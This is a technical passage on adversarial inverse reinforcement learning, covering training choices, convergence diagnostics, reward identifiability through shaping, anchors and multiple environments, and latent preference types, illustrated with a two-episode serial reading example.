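Discriminator-actor-critic reuses past transitions to train both the policy and the classifier, with a gradient penalty to prevent overfitting. In principle, the classifier should reweight old transitions to match the current policy, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training worked well without the weights. The method needed about a tenth as much simulated experience as earlier methods. This reduction matters most when simulation requires a lot of computation. If an analyst knows the transition rule, as in the Singapore travel survey, simulating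 new days takes little computation, so there is less reason to accept the complications of reusing old data.

### Replacing PPO with soft actor-critic

The algorithm used to train the policy can affect imitation and reward recovery in opposite ways. In the first version of *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Zhou (2024) compared AIRL using PPO with AIRL using SAC. PPO learns from the current policy's transitions, while SAC also reuses old ones and adds an entropy bonus. On two mazes and a four-legged robot called Ant, SAC learned faster and scored higher with the same amount of simulated experience.

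The researchers then tested each learned reward by using it to train a new policy in a changed environment, such as a maze with different walls or an Ant with longer legs. Rewards learned with SAC performed poorly in all five tests, while those learned with PPO did well, especially when SAC trained the new policy. The researchers therefore recommended a hybrid that uses PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new policy. In all five tests, its results were close to those of a policy trained on the true reward.

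For the reward tests, Zhang and Zhou trained AIRL longer with PPO than with SAC, for 5 million steps versus 1.5 million on the mazes and 10 million versus 3 million on Ant. They chose these lengths so that each policy had stopped improving by the end. But a policy can stop improving before its reward has settled, so the longer training with PPO may explain some of the difference in results.

Their theoretical explanation concerns the entropy bonus. If the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, they show that AIRL with SAC recovers

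$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[u(s')]-u(s)+\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb E[\log\pi^*(a'\mid s')],$$

where $u$ is some function of the state and $\alpha$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. The last term depends on how the demonstrator behaves in the next state, and therefore on the original environment. It can mislead a new policy when the environment changes.

This result assumes that the demonstrator plans without an entropy bonus while the learner plans with one. If both use the same bonus, the entropy terms in their soft Bellman equations cancel and the extra term disappears. Fu and colleagues' own proof uses the soft equation for both. For people modelled as noisy planners, the theorem identifies a problem with using the wrong amount of entropy, but it does not show that entropy itself prevents reward recovery.

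A later paper offered a different explanation. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute SAC's poor rewards to the variance that comes from learning on old data. To correct for old data, an algorithm can weight each action by $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$, where $b$ is the policy that generated it. The average weight is 1 and its variance is

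$$\mathbb E_b[\rho^2]-1,$$

which is zero only if the two policies are the same. For coin-tossing readers and a current reading rate of 71.9 per cent, the variance is 0.19. However, SAC in its usual form does not use these weights, so the formula does not directly explain its results. None of the experiments varied the entropy bonus or the age of the data alone, and either could be responsible.

The hybrid is a reasonable default for large problems, provided the new policy is trained on the reward function $g$. The published algorithm instead trains it on the full training signal, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is zero everywhere after perfect training. In a small problem with a known transition rule, exact planning with the soft Bellman equation removes the need to choose between PPO and SAC.

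### What the convergence results prove

At AIRL's equilibrium, $f$ equals the soft advantage, but alternating updates are not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. In the 50-episode serial, exact updates move away from it. Training with neural networks has the further difficulty that neither the classifier nor the policy is ever exactly optimal.

Related methods that replace the classifier with the likelihood of the observed choices have stronger guarantees. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) presents an algorithm that alternates one policy improvement with one small update to the reward. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to a stationary solution, where the slope of the likelihood is zero, and bounds the time required. If the reward is linear in its features, this is the maximum-entropy IRL solution. If the reward is a neural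 network, a stationary solution may not be the best one.

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives guarantees for the recovered reward itself, and shows that the best policy under that reward is close to the demonstrator's. But it proves convergence only on average over runs, so a single run could still give a poor result. The algorithm also has to re-estimate the value of every action in every state at each step, which is impractical in a large problem.

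A method that eventually converges can still get worse during training. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) notes that the usual rules for shrinking the reward's step size do not ensure progress at every step. It proposes a reward update that never lowers the likelihood if the analyst can compute the optimal policy exactly. None of these three results applies to AIRL's classifier, so analysts using AIRL have to check each run.

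### Signs that training has settled

Training aims to reach the point where the classifier cannot distinguish real transitions from simulated ones, so its accuracy is 50 per cent. But accuracy is a weak test with human choices because they are so variable. The next table shows the exact run on the serial. It uses the reward implied by the updated policy, with the reward for leaving fixed at zero.

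| Simulated reading rate, episode 1 | Best possible accuracy | Sum of $\exp(f)$ at episode 2 | Reward for reading episode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 60.0% | 1.328 | −0.24 |
| 0.719 | 52.4% | 0.924 | −0.57 |
| 0.648 | 50.7% | 1.025 | −0.48 |
| 0.669 | 50.2% | 0.993 | −0.51 |
| 0.664 | 50.0% | 1.000 | −0.50 |

Even when the simulated readers decide by coin toss, the best classifier is right only 60 per cent of the time. In the second row, its accuracy is 52.4 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although the simulated reading rate is still more than five percentage points too high. A classifier that is too small or too heavily regularised can also score 50 per cent against a poor policy. The analyst should therefore measure accuracy on people not used to train the classifier, and check that a newly trained classifier does no better.

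Occupancy gaps are more informative. For a serial, the analyst compares the shares of real and simulated readers who reach each episode. For a travel survey, the analyst compares the shares of real and simulated people who are at home, at work or travelling at each time of day. A gap matters if it is larger than sampling error. With 10,000 real readers, the standard error of the reading rate for episode 1 is about half a percentage point, so the analyst can hardly distinguish the fourth row from the solution using those records.

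AIRL provides another check when the actions are discrete and the transitions deterministic. At equilibrium, $\exp(f)$ gives people's choice probabilities, so it should sum to 1 over the available actions in every state. In the exact run, the sum for a state equals the ratio of real to simulated visits to that state. A sum well above 1 means the simulation reaches the state too rarely, and the state's value is still partly an artefact of training.

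Orsini and colleagues ranked their settings by the true reward of each simulated task, but nobody knows the true reward behind people's choices. An analyst can instead compare the log-likelihoods that AIRL and a behavioural clone assign to held-out choices. If AIRL does much worse, either its policy has not converged or the restrictions on the reward don't fit how people choose.

The reward should be checked separately from the policy, because it can keep changing after the policy looks stable. Zhang and colleagues saved the reward at six points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the mazes and between 9 and 10 million for Ant, and trained new policies on each. The new policies performed consistently well, which is better evidence than a good result from the final reward alone. The analyst can run the same check with choice data by freezing $g$, solving the planning problem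 from scratch, and comparing the result with people's choices.

The analyst should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. Five seeds are common in this literature, though Kostrikov and colleagues used ten. Before comparing the rewards, the analyst should put them on a common scale, for example by fixing the reward for leaving at zero in every run. If the policies differ widely, training has not settled. If the policies agree but the rewards do not, longer training may not help, because the records may fit more than one reward.

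## When the learned reward can be read as preferences

The true reward and the log-probability reward fit the serial's original records equally well, but they lead to different predictions of what readers would do under the cancellation policy. An analyst therefore needs a reason to choose one of the rewards that fit before reading AIRL's $g$ as someone's preferences. The choice can be based on a restriction on what the reward depends on, a payoff the analyst already knows, or records of choices made under different rules.

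### Rewards that fit the same choices

Take a reward $r$ and add the discounted change in a shaping potential $\Phi$, which can be any function of the state that equals zero once the process has ended:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The new reward leads to exactly the same choices. To prove this, let $Q$ and $V$ solve the soft Bellman equation under $r$, and try $Q'=Q-\Phi$ and $V'=V-\Phi$ as the solution under $r'$. In the first line of the equation, the potential of the next state cancels:

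$$\mathbb E\big[r'(s,a,s')+\gamma V'(s')\big]=r(s,a)-\Phi(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(s')+V(s')-\Phi(s')\big]=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

In the second line, $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\sigma\log\sum_a\exp\Big\{\frac{Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)}{\sigma}\Big\}=V(s)-\Phi(s).$$

Both lines hold, and the equation has only one solution, so $Q'$ and $V'$ are that solution. The value of every action in a state drops by the same amount, and the logit rule depends only on differences between action values, so no choice probability changes. econirl's *Identification and Anchors* gives the same proof with the sign of the potential reversed. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the corresponding result for perfectly consistent planners in 1999.

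Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the converse. If the transition rule and discount factor are known, the rewards that fit a noisy planner's choices are exactly these, one for each possible value function $v$:

$$r_v(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

A planner with the reward $r_v$ will behave as observed for any $v$ the analyst chooses. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the records contain only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ degrees of freedom, one for each state.

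This description depends on the logit form of the noise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the set of fitting rewards can be larger under other forms of noise, such as those under which a planner never takes some actions. If an action is never taken, we can infer only an upper limit on its value.

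The two-episode serial has four rewards and two reading rates, so $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ are free. The table shows three of the possible choices. The last column gives the predicted reading rate for episode 1 if the publisher cancels the serial half the time.

| $v(1)$, $v(2)$ | Read 1 | Leave 1 | Read 2 | Leave 2 | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.091, 1.313 (true) | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.523 |
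| 0, 0 | −0.409 | −1.091 | −0.313 | −1.313 | 0.664 |
| 1.091, 3 | −2.018 | 0 | 2.687 | 1.687 | 0.339 |

The second row is the log-probability reward, with entries log 0.664, log 0.336, log 0.731 and log 0.269. All three rows reproduce the original reading rates exactly. Under the cancellation, the log-odds of reading episode 1 are

$$0.682-0.45\,v(2),$$

and the original records place no limit on $v(2)$. By choosing it, the analyst could get any prediction between 0 and 1.

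The shaping proof holds for every transition rule, but it concerns $r'$, which depends on the next state. The rewards in the table are averages over the next state under the old rule, so changing the rule causes problems. If an analyst had the true $g$ and $h$ and kept the whole AIRL score, $g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, reading episode 1 would score −0.409 if episode 2 appeared and −1.591 if it did not, and the predicted reading rate would be the correct 0.523. But everyone who read episode 1 in the original records went on to see episode 2, so an analyst cannot tell from them how much of the payoff comes from reading and how much from what follows.

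### The theorem behind AIRL

Fu and colleagues dealt with this ambiguity by letting $g$ depend only on the state. They proved that AIRL then recovers the true reward up to a constant, if people are noisy planners with the discount factor and noise scale that the analyst assumes, and if all of the following hold:

- the true reward depends only on the state, so it can be written $r(s)$;
- the analyst restricts $g$ in the same way;
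- transitions are deterministic;
- transitions are decomposable, which means that all states are linked;
- training reaches the exact optimum, where $f$ equals the soft advantage for every transition.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

The proof starts from the last condition. For every possible transition,

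$$g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Write $\Delta=h-V$ for the error in the potential and rearrange:

$$g(s)-r(s)-\Delta(s)=-\gamma\,\Delta(s').$$

The left-hand side depends only on $s$, so $\Delta$ must take the same value in every state that can follow $s$. If all states are linked, $\Delta$ is therefore a constant $c$, which gives $h=V+c$ and $g=r+(1-\gamma)c$. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choices in an endless process. If the process ends, setting $h$ to zero in the final state makes $c$ zero as well.

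A reward recovered in this way also gives the right choices under any other transition rule, a property that Fu and colleagues call disentanglement. They add a converse, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any disentangled reward must too. In their three-state example, action $a$ leads from S to A and action $b$ leads from S to B. Returning to S gives a reward of +1 from A and −1 from B. A shaped reward could instead give +1 for choosing $a$, and the planner would still always choose $a$. If the two actions then swapped destinations, a planner with the shaped reward would keep choosing $a$ and would receive a true reward of −1 each time it returned from B.

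The converse holds for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. As stated, it also covers rewards that depend on the next state, but it fails there because the shaped reward $r'$ depends on the next state and still gives the right choices under every transition rule.

### What the linking condition requires

Ordinary choice data can easily violate this condition. In the serial, nothing leads to episode 1, so that state is not linked to any other. Every reader receives any payoff for being at episode 1, whatever they do next, so no analyst could detect it. The undetected payoff does no harm as long as every reader still starts there.

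In the Singapore travel survey, the state includes the time of day. Every state at 8:00 leads to one at 8:15, so states at different times are never linked. Cao and colleagues' general argument implies that, with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every state at 8:00 and subtracting 1 from the reward of every state at 8:15 changes no choices. Researchers could still use a state-only reward to compare being at home with being at work at 8:15, if those states are linked, but they could not use it to tell whether people prefer 8:00 to 8:15.

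Cao and colleagues also found the condition imprecise about the role of actions. Suppose people have only one available action, which can lead to any state at random. Every state is linked to every other, but nobody makes a choice from which an analyst could learn. Cao and colleagues' own criterion concerns functions of the state whose expected next value, in any given state, does not depend on the action taken. If a state-only reward fits the records at all, it is unique up to a constant exactly when all such functions are constant. With deterministic transitions, this criterion reduces to the linking condition.

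The criterion also covers random transitions, so in principle an analyst may still find a state-only reward when transitions are random, but AIRL's discriminator handles them poorly.

### Transfer tests on mazes and robots

Fu and colleagues' first experiment tested a case their theorem doesn't cover. They generated decision problems with 16 states, four actions, random transitions and a reward only in state 0. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. With a reward that could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped version of the soft advantage. Under a new transition rule, the state-only reward led to optimal choices, while the other reward led to choices only slightly better than random.

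Two larger tests changed the environment after training. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze by going around the left side of a wall, and in the test it had to go around the right side. In the other, the simulated robot Ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

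| Method | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, original policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. On Ant, the robot trained with it learned a new way of moving, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. Its score was about 41 per cent of the score achieved with the true reward. With the other methods, the robot did not move forwards at all.

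The two AIRL rows are better evidence about identification than the comparison with GAIL, because they differ only in what the reward is allowed to depend on. GAIL provides no reward, so the researchers could only reuse its old policy, and a policy that copies the old route or gait can be expected to fail when that route is blocked or the legs are missing.

Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On another simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811.2. All of the demonstrators were policies that the researchers had trained on a known reward, so these tests show that AIRL can recover a reward from artificial behaviour, but not that it can do so from human behaviour.

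### Why the theorem rarely fits human choices

Rawat and Rust note that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in economics, because payoffs usually depend on what people do. Episode 2 of the serial is a simple case. Reading it and leaving it both lead to the end, so with a state-only reward both actions have the same $Q$:

$$Q(2,\text{read})=r(2)+0=Q(2,\text{leave}).$$

With any state-only reward, the model predicts a reading rate of 0.5, although the true rate is 0.731. More training therefore cannot help.

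An analyst can detect this problem before training. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward fits only if some value function can explain every difference between actions by the states they lead to. At episode 2 the log-odds of reading are 1, but both actions lead to the same state, so no value function can explain the difference.

Sometimes the analyst can meet the condition by redefining the states. The analyst could give readers who finish episode 2 a different final state from readers who leave, and assign each episode's reward one step later, to the state that follows. Reaching episode 2 would then be worth −0.5/0.9 = −0.556 and finishing it 1/0.9 = 1.111. These rewards depend only on the state and fit the records exactly.

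But the model now applies the penalty for reading episode 1 only to readers who go on to see episode 2. If the publisher cancels the serial half the time, half of those who read episode 1 avoid the penalty, and the model predicts a reading rate of 0.584 instead of 0.523. To correct this, the analyst would need to add a state for people who read episode 1 and then find the serial cancelled, but the original records contain nobody in that state.

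*Simulation Study*, from the econirl package, describes two simulated cases, one designed to meet the theorem's conditions and one that does not meet them. In both, the package's developers chose the rewards, transitions and choice probabilities in advance and hid the true reward and policy from the estimator. In the second case, rewards depend on actions, and people can leave for a final state. AIRL with a state-only reward failed every check on that case.

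econirl's *Identification Boundary* gives more detail: the estimate failed all eight numerical checks, and its choice probabilities were a total variation distance of 0.40 from the true ones. For a choice between two options, that distance is simply the gap in the probability of either one, so 0.40 means an error of 40 percentage points. The corresponding error at episode 2 of the serial is 23 points. The second case did include an option to leave with a known payoff, but a state-only reward has no way to use that information. The failure is therefore evidence against the state-only restriction, and it does not test a version of AIRL that uses the known payoff.

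econirl recommends suspecting a misspecified reward if the distance is still above 0.10 after 200 rounds and the classifier's loss has settled above log 2, or 0.693. A classifier that always answers 1/2 has a loss of exactly log 2, so a higher loss means that its score cannot even represent that answer. With real data the true policy is unknown, but the analyst can compare the model's choice probabilities with the observed shares.

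Letting $g$ depend on the action solves the problem of fit but brings back the original ambiguity, because every reward $r_v$ is again compatible with the discriminator.

### Anchors

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state. In the serial, leaving is the natural action to fix, so the analyst sets its reward to 0 at both episodes and the value of the end state to 0.

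These choices leave only one possible reward. Suppose that $r$ and $r'$ both fit the records and both satisfy the anchors. They can then differ only by a shaping potential with $\Phi(\text{end})=0$. Leaving leads straight to the end, so

$$0=r'(s,\text{leave})-r(s,\text{leave})=\gamma\,\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(s)=-\Phi(s).$$

The potential is therefore zero at both episodes, and $r$ and $r'$ are identical.

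The function $h$ inside AIRL is a different matter, since the anchors force it to equal the value. For leaving, the score is now just $-h(s)$, and at equilibrium it equals the log-probability of leaving. Hence $h(1)=-\log 0.336=1.091$ and $h(2)=-\log 0.269=1.313$. The scores for reading then give the rewards:

$$g(1,\text{read})=\log 0.664+1.091-0.9\times1.313=-0.5,$$
$$g(2,\text{read})=\log 0.731+1.313=1.$$

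Lee, Sudhir and Wang used anchors of this kind in their study of serialised fiction.

The anchor need not end the process. If action $a_0$ has a known reward $r_0(s)$ in every state, econirl shows that the values must satisfy

$$V(s)=r_0(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a_0\big]-\sigma\log\pi(a_0\mid s).$$

Like the soft Bellman equation, this has exactly one solution. The analyst then recovers the other rewards from the values and the choice probabilities. The method needs people to take the anchor action often enough for the analyst to estimate its probability. If 5 per cent of readers leave a serial at a given episode, 200 recorded readers would include about ten leavers, and the standard error of $\log\pi(\text{leave}\mid s)$ would be about 0.31.

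The features chosen for the two-feature maximum-entropy model of the serial set the reward for leaving to zero. A neural network for $g(s,a)$ has no such restriction unless the analyst adds it. Weight decay or another penalty will still make training settle on one of the rewards that fit the data, but which one depends on the penalty.

AIRL still has difficulty with random transitions when anchors are used, a problem that econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries* describes separately from the need for a normalisation. If the publisher was already cancelling the serial half the time when the analyst collected the records, training could reduce the classifier's loss by making $h(2)$ smaller than its true value, which would bias the estimated rewards. Methods that use the average value of the next state avoid this problem.

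### When the anchor is a guess

Setting one option's reward to zero is harmless in a one-off choice, where only differences between options matter, but in a sequential model it is an assumption about behaviour that the analyst cannot test by checking the model's fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but the rewards are wrong and predictions under new rules may be too.

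Suppose that readers who leave at episode 2 are annoyed at not knowing how the story ends, so that leaving there is worth −0.5. If the observed reading rates are the same as before, the true reward is 0.5 for reading episode 2 and −0.05 for reading episode 1. An analyst who fixes leaving at zero still reports 1 for episode 2 and −0.5 for episode 1, and concludes that readers dislike episode 1, although they are nearly indifferent to it. If the publisher cancels the serial half the time, the analyst predicts a reading rate of 0.523, but the true rate is 0.578.

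An error that is the same in every state can also matter. If readers gain 1 whenever they choose to leave, perhaps because they start another book, the true rate under the cancellation is 0.411. A reader whose serial is cancelled never chooses to leave and so misses that gain. Whether this is realistic depends on what people do after a cancellation, which the original records do not cover.

By contrast, an error at episode 1 alone would not affect this prediction. It would shift the rewards for reading and leaving there by the same amount, and the log-odds under the cancellation depend only on $v(2)$. An analyst should therefore identify and examine the anchors that a particular prediction relies on.

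Leaving is a convincing anchor when it permanently ends the relationship and the outside alternatives are about equally good in every state. It is less convincing when people leave because of something in the state, such as a cliffhanger, or when they can come back later. An equally simple normalisation can give a different answer. Rawat and Rust mention one proposed by van der Laan and colleagues, in which some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. If that policy chooses reading or leaving with equal probability, the rewards for reading and leaving episode 2 become 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted reading rate under the cancellation is 0.578.

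### Watching people under two sets of rules

More varied data can replace the guess. Cao and colleagues proved that if two noisy planners have the same reward but face sufficiently different transition rules, or have sufficiently different discount factors, their choices together determine the reward up to a constant. Each planner's choices alone fit many rewards, one for each possible value function. The two settings differ enough if no non-constant change to one planner's value function can be matched by a change to the other's that keeps their rewards equal.

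In the serial, suppose the publisher announces the cancellation policy and the analyst records choices before and after. The reading rate for episode 1 falls from 0.664 to 0.523, and its log-odds fall from 0.682 to 0.091. The difference has to equal $0.45\,v(2)$, so

$$v(2)=\frac{0.682-0.091}{0.45}=1.313.$$

The reward for leaving episode 2 is therefore $\log 0.269+1.313=0$. The analyst has now estimated a number that previously had to be assumed, and could have discovered the annoyed readers in the same way. $v(1)$ can still take any value, because nothing leads to episode 1. The method still assumes the end state has value zero, whether readers get there by choice or by cancellation.

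The estimate's precision depends on how much the rules change. With 10,000 readers before and after, the standard error of $v(2)$ is about 0.065. If the publisher cancelled only 5 per cent of the time, the standard error would be about 0.66, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

Cao and colleagues tested the theorem on a random problem with ten states and five actions, and gave the estimator the exact choice probabilities. With a single discount factor of 0.95, the estimator reproduced the policy almost perfectly from each of six starting points but found the wrong reward every time. When they added the choices of a planner with a discount factor of 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

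Their condition is hard to check as written. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a check on the rank of a matrix. The analyst builds this matrix by stacking the two environments' transition matrices, adjusted for discounting. With $n$ states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the rank is $2n-1$. In 100 random problems with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid with 100 squares, changing how often a move went astray from 40 to 20 per cent was enough to meet the condition.

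Some rewards cannot be recovered, however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the state includes something that evolves independently of people's actions and of the rest of the state, such as the weather. People may enjoy sunshine, but they get it whatever they choose, so their choices don't depend on that part of the reward.

Applying these results to people also requires assuming that the reward stays the same when the rules change. If the cancellation policy attracted different readers to the serial, the fall in reading would reflect both a change in incentives and a change in who was reading. Using different discount factors is harder still, because the analyst has to know both factors and find two groups with the same tastes.

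### Predictions that do not need the full reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an analyst must know the reward up to a constant to make correct predictions under every possible transition rule. But most practical questions concern one particular change, and some of these have the same answer under every reward that fits the data.

Suppose the publisher gives readers a bonus worth 0.3, in units of noise, for reading episode 2. The bonus raises the log-odds of reading it from 1 to 1.3. It also raises the value of episode 2 by

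$$\log\big(0.731\,e^{0.3}+0.269\big)=0.228,$$

which depends only on the observed choice probabilities. The log-odds of reading episode 1 rise by 0.9 × 0.228, so its reading rate goes from 0.664 to 0.708. Every row of the first table gives this answer, including the log-probability reward.

The same is true if the publisher removes an option. If everyone who starts the serial had to finish it, all three rewards would predict a reading rate of 0.599 for episode 1. The shaping proof explains both results because it holds for any set of available actions and any added payoff, as long as each remaining action leads to the same next states as before. Predictions depend on the choice of reward when actions lead to different next states, as they do with the cancellation. Estimates of how well off readers are always depend on that choice, since $v$ is itself free.

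A prediction that is sensitive to the anchor may still vary little over the plausible range of anchors. If the analyst assumes only that leaving episode 2 is worth between −0.5 and 0.5, the reading rate under the cancellation lies between 0.467 and 0.578. The whole range is below the current 0.664, so the analyst can be confident that the policy would reduce reading, without knowing exactly by how much.

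Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether the fitted rewards will predict behaviour in a particular new environment. If observing people there could not narrow the set of fitting rewards, then every reward in the set predicts their behaviour there correctly. The analyst can check this from the transition rules alone, by comparing the ranks of two matrices. In one of their examples, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. They observed the firm's choices at two levels of productivity risk, 0.02 and 0.04. These choices were far from determining a unique reward, since the rank was 552 and uniqueness required 799, but the fitted reward still predicted the firm's choices correctly when the risk was 0.6. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, all of which were known, the same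 two sets of choices determined it exactly.

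## People with different preferences

Anchors and changes in the rules can leave only one reward that fits the observed choices, but one reward may not be enough for everybody. So far, we have assumed that all readers of the two-episode serial have the same tastes. Suppose instead that half of the 10,000 readers are fans and half are casual readers. If we fix the reward for leaving at zero, each group's choices determine its rewards.

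| | Start | Read episode 1 | Read episode 2 | Reward, episode 1 | Reward, episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 4,050 (90%) | 0.12 | 2.20 |
| Casual readers | 5,000 | 2,142 (43%) | 806 (38%) | −0.71 | −0.51 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 6,642 (66%) | 4,856 (73%) | −0.50 | 1.00 |

The totals are the same as before, so a single reward still fits them exactly. An analyst who pools the readers concludes that they dislike episode 1 and like episode 2, but no reader has those tastes. Fans like both episodes and casual readers dislike both.

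The error arises because many casual readers leave early, so fans make up 50 per cent of the readers at episode 1 and 68 per cent at episode 2. This raises the pooled reading rate from 66 to 73 per cent, although the rate rises in neither group. The single reward represents this change in the audience as a difference between the episodes.

The pooled model also makes wrong predictions. If the publisher cancels the serial half the time, 76 per cent of fans and 38 per cent of casual readers start it, or 56.9 per cent overall. The model predicts 52.3 per cent, which overstates the fall in reading by about half, even though its fit is perfect and its anchors are correct.

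### Using what the analyst knows about each person

If preferences vary with characteristics that the analyst can observe, the simplest remedy is to include those characteristics in the model. The reward becomes $g(s,a,x)$, where $x$ might contain age, income and occupation, as in the travel model for Singapore. The policy must also depend on $x$, because otherwise the discriminator would divide by an average choice probability that is wrong for most individuals.

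Observed characteristics may be enough for the model. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) studies ships in Arctic waters and compares describing the conditions each ship faces with inferring a hidden code for each vessel. The results favoured the observed conditions. A hidden code does not necessarily improve the learned reward, even when the model actively uses it, because the state may already explain why the ships behave differently.

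Age and income are unlikely to separate fans of a serial neatly from casual readers. If 70 per cent of younger readers are fans, a reward function estimated for younger readers still describes a mixture of fans and casual readers.

Past behaviour is more informative, but it is ambiguous. Suppose the publisher releases a second serial just like the first. Of the people who finished the first, 83 per cent are fans, so 82 per cent of the group read the new opening episode. Of those who left the first at once, 15 per cent are fans, and 50 per cent of the group read the new episode. A single-reward model with past reading in its state will reproduce this gap, but will represent it as an effect of finishing a serial. A publisher might then pay people to finish one, expecting them to read more afterwards, but in this example they would not, because finishing a serial doesn't change anyone's tastes.

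### Estimating hidden types

The alternative is to assume that the population contains a few types of people, each with its own reward, and to infer each person's type from their choices. Lee, Sudhir and Wang combined this idea with AIRL. econirl's *AIRL-Het* (short for heterogeneous AIRL) documents a software version.

Each type $k$ has a share of the population $\lambda_k$, a reward $g_k$, a potential $h_k$ and a policy $\pi_k$. A person keeps the same type throughout the record. If the analyst knew the policies and shares, Bayes' rule would give the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$:

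$$q_{ik}=\frac{\lambda_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\sum_j\lambda_j\prod_t\pi_j(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}.$$

The product runs over the person's whole history. The transition probabilities do not appear because they are the same for every type and cancel.

In the serial, a fan finishes both episodes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a casual reader with probability 0.428 × 0.376 = 0.161. Since the groups are equally large, someone who finishes is a fan with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.161) = 0.834. Someone who finishes three such serials is a fan with probability 0.992.

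The analyst does not know the policies in advance, and learning them requires knowing who belongs to which type. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm deals with this by alternating between the two problems:

1. Choose the number of types and give each one a different starting reward. If the rewards were identical, everyone would get the same type probabilities and the types would never separate.
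2. Calculate $q_{ik}$ for every person from their whole history, using the current policies and shares.
3. Set each share $\lambda_k$ to the average of $q_{ik}$ over people.
4. Train a separate AIRL discriminator for each type. Every real transition counts with weight $q_{ik}$, and the simulated transitions come from that type's policy.
5. Reapply the anchors, then solve the soft Bellman equation under $g_k$ to get a new policy for each type.
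6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policies settle, then return to step 2. Stop when the likelihood of the histories no longer changes noticeably.

For type $k$, the discriminator in step 4 maximises

$$\sum_i q_{ik}\sum_t\log D_k(s_t^i,a_t^i,s_{t+1}^i)+\sum_{\text{simulated}}\log\{1-D_k(s,a,s')\}.$$

A finished serial therefore counts as 0.834 of a real example for the fans' discriminator and 0.166 for the casual readers'. Over all 4,856 finished serials, the fans' weights add up to 4,050, the number that fans actually finished. The analyst should also scale the weights so that real and simulated transitions have equal totals for each type. Otherwise, the log-odds would partly reflect the type's size.

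For step 1, econirl can either start with random rewards or group histories by how often each action occurs and compute a starting reward for each group. The second option typically needs fewer rounds.

In ordinary EM, the likelihood cannot fall from one round to the next because the second half of each round improves it. Here the discriminator optimises a different objective, so this is not guaranteed. If the likelihood falls or oscillates, the cause may be unstable adversarial training within one of the types.

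Anchors identify each type's reward for the same reasons as in a uniform population, but rewards are harder to compare between types. The model sets the reward for leaving to zero for everyone, so if casual readers have better things to do with their evenings than fans do, their estimated reward for reading is lower even if they like the story just as much. Rewards are also measured in units of the noise in each type's choices, and one type may choose more erratically than another. The fans' 2.20 and the casual readers' −0.51 describe how each group chooses, but the difference between them doesn't reliably show which group enjoys episode 2 more.

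Economists had already used hidden types in dynamic discrete choice models. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) follows an approach that Arcidiacono and Miller proposed in 2011. It explicitly assumes that the analyst knows the number of types in advance, and that a person's type is independent of the states in which the analyst observes them. The second assumption is easy to violate. If the platform's records began at episode 2, 68 per cent of the people in them would be fans, and the share would differ again in records that began at a later episode of a longer serial.

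In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022), the hidden code can change at every step. A high-level policy picks the next code based on the state and the previous code, a low-level policy picks the action, and an EM-style procedure infers the codes from unlabelled demonstrations. This would suit a reader who alternates between catching up quickly and browsing, while fixed types suit lasting differences, such as a general reluctance to pay.

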